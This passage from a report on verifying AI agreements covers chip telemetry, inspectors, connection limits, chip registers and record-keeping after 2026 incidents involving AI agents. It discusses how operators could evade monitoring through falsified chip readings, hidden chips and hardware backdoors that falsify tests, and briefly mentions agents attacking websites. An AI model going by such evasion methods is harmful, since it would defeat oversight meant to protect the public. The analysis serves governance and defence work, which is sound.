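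Chips also report their own power use and temperature, so the inspector wouldn't need to install anything. Rahman and Tajdari, whose results Kimpson summarises, used these readings to recognise training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But the operator controls the software that collects the readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp argue that they can't be trusted on their own when the operator has a reason to cheat.

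### When inspectors can replace technology

Governments may not have to wait for these tools. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible various options were and how long each would take to develop, assuming strong political support.

| Option | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, their owners and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
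| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use and other readings with a record of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Packaging that shows signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Proof that a tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Partial recomputation | Medium | 1–5 years |
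| Secure processors attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of the quickest options involve people entering the data centre. An inspector who can read all the code could recognise a banned training run without new technology, but could also steal the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such inspectors might live on site and have limited contact with their home country. In an emergency, inspectors could simply confirm that the power was off.

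Connection limits are a promising compromise because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers text questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors and cameras would make sure nobody changed the wiring. The limits might also block permitted work with images or video, and they could become ineffective if methods of training over slow connections improve.

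A register of AI chips would be easy to set up but hard to complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Inspectors would also need to confirm that registered chips stayed where they were. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location, partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with the company's servers. Because the software is optional, it does little to catch smugglers, though it can help honest owners.

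The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would first rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, then rely more on the chips' security features as these improved. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

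### Hidden chips, stolen secrets and backdoors

No check inside a known data centre can detect work on chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found more attention to controlling declared chips than to finding hidden ones. They suggest tracking every new chip from the factory, so that governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. This makes sense for future chips, but finding the ones already sold would still be difficult.

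The search for undeclared chips will get harder as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail before the monitoring of declared chips does, because inspectors can watch every declared chip, even if a violation requires only a few. Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement probably can't permanently stop any given ability from spreading. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, which would give others time to prepare defences. Even if a permanent ban would eventually fail, a delay of a few years could still be valuable.

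Even a simple power sensor could expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of models and even their weights. Their own method worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. A slower sensor might therefore be enough and might reveal less, though they did not measure how much less.

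Either side could also hide a backdoor (a secret function for spying or cheating) in a chip or monitoring device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides study the designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. This would be slow and expensive, and might still miss a backdoor. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a device that never requires both sides to trust the same processor. A glass splitter would divide the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the operator could see exactly what the inspector received.

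The trusted cluster is harder to protect, because it may need the same type of chip as the operator's data centre. If the operator's country made that chip, a backdoor in it could falsify the test. Baker and colleagues suggest also running the operator's program on another supplier's chips and comparing the results. The comparison would again have to allow for rounding differences.

### What these records would add after an incident

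The AI agents in the 2026 incidents ran on models that developers had already trained, so a detector of hidden training would have been little help. A power sensor can't distinguish an agent attacking a website from one summarising it.

Signed records from chips, or hashes of the data leaving a data centre, might show which version of a model produced a command, on which machines and when. This is the model version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun found missing.

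In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators had to sample messages to estimate how many transcripts were missing, and they reconstructed most of the times themselves. If OpenAI had deposited a time-stamped hash of each agent's record with an outside body as the agent worked, the investigators could have counted the missing records and checked that nobody had altered the rest. The Australian government could likewise have checked for alterations in any transcript of the Medicare breach that OpenAI gave it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the underlying data, a large model's inputs and outputs, adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

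The records would not show why an agent acted as it did. They would identify the person who gave it instructions only if the company had linked the records to an account. There would be no records if an attacker ran a downloaded model on unmonitored chips.
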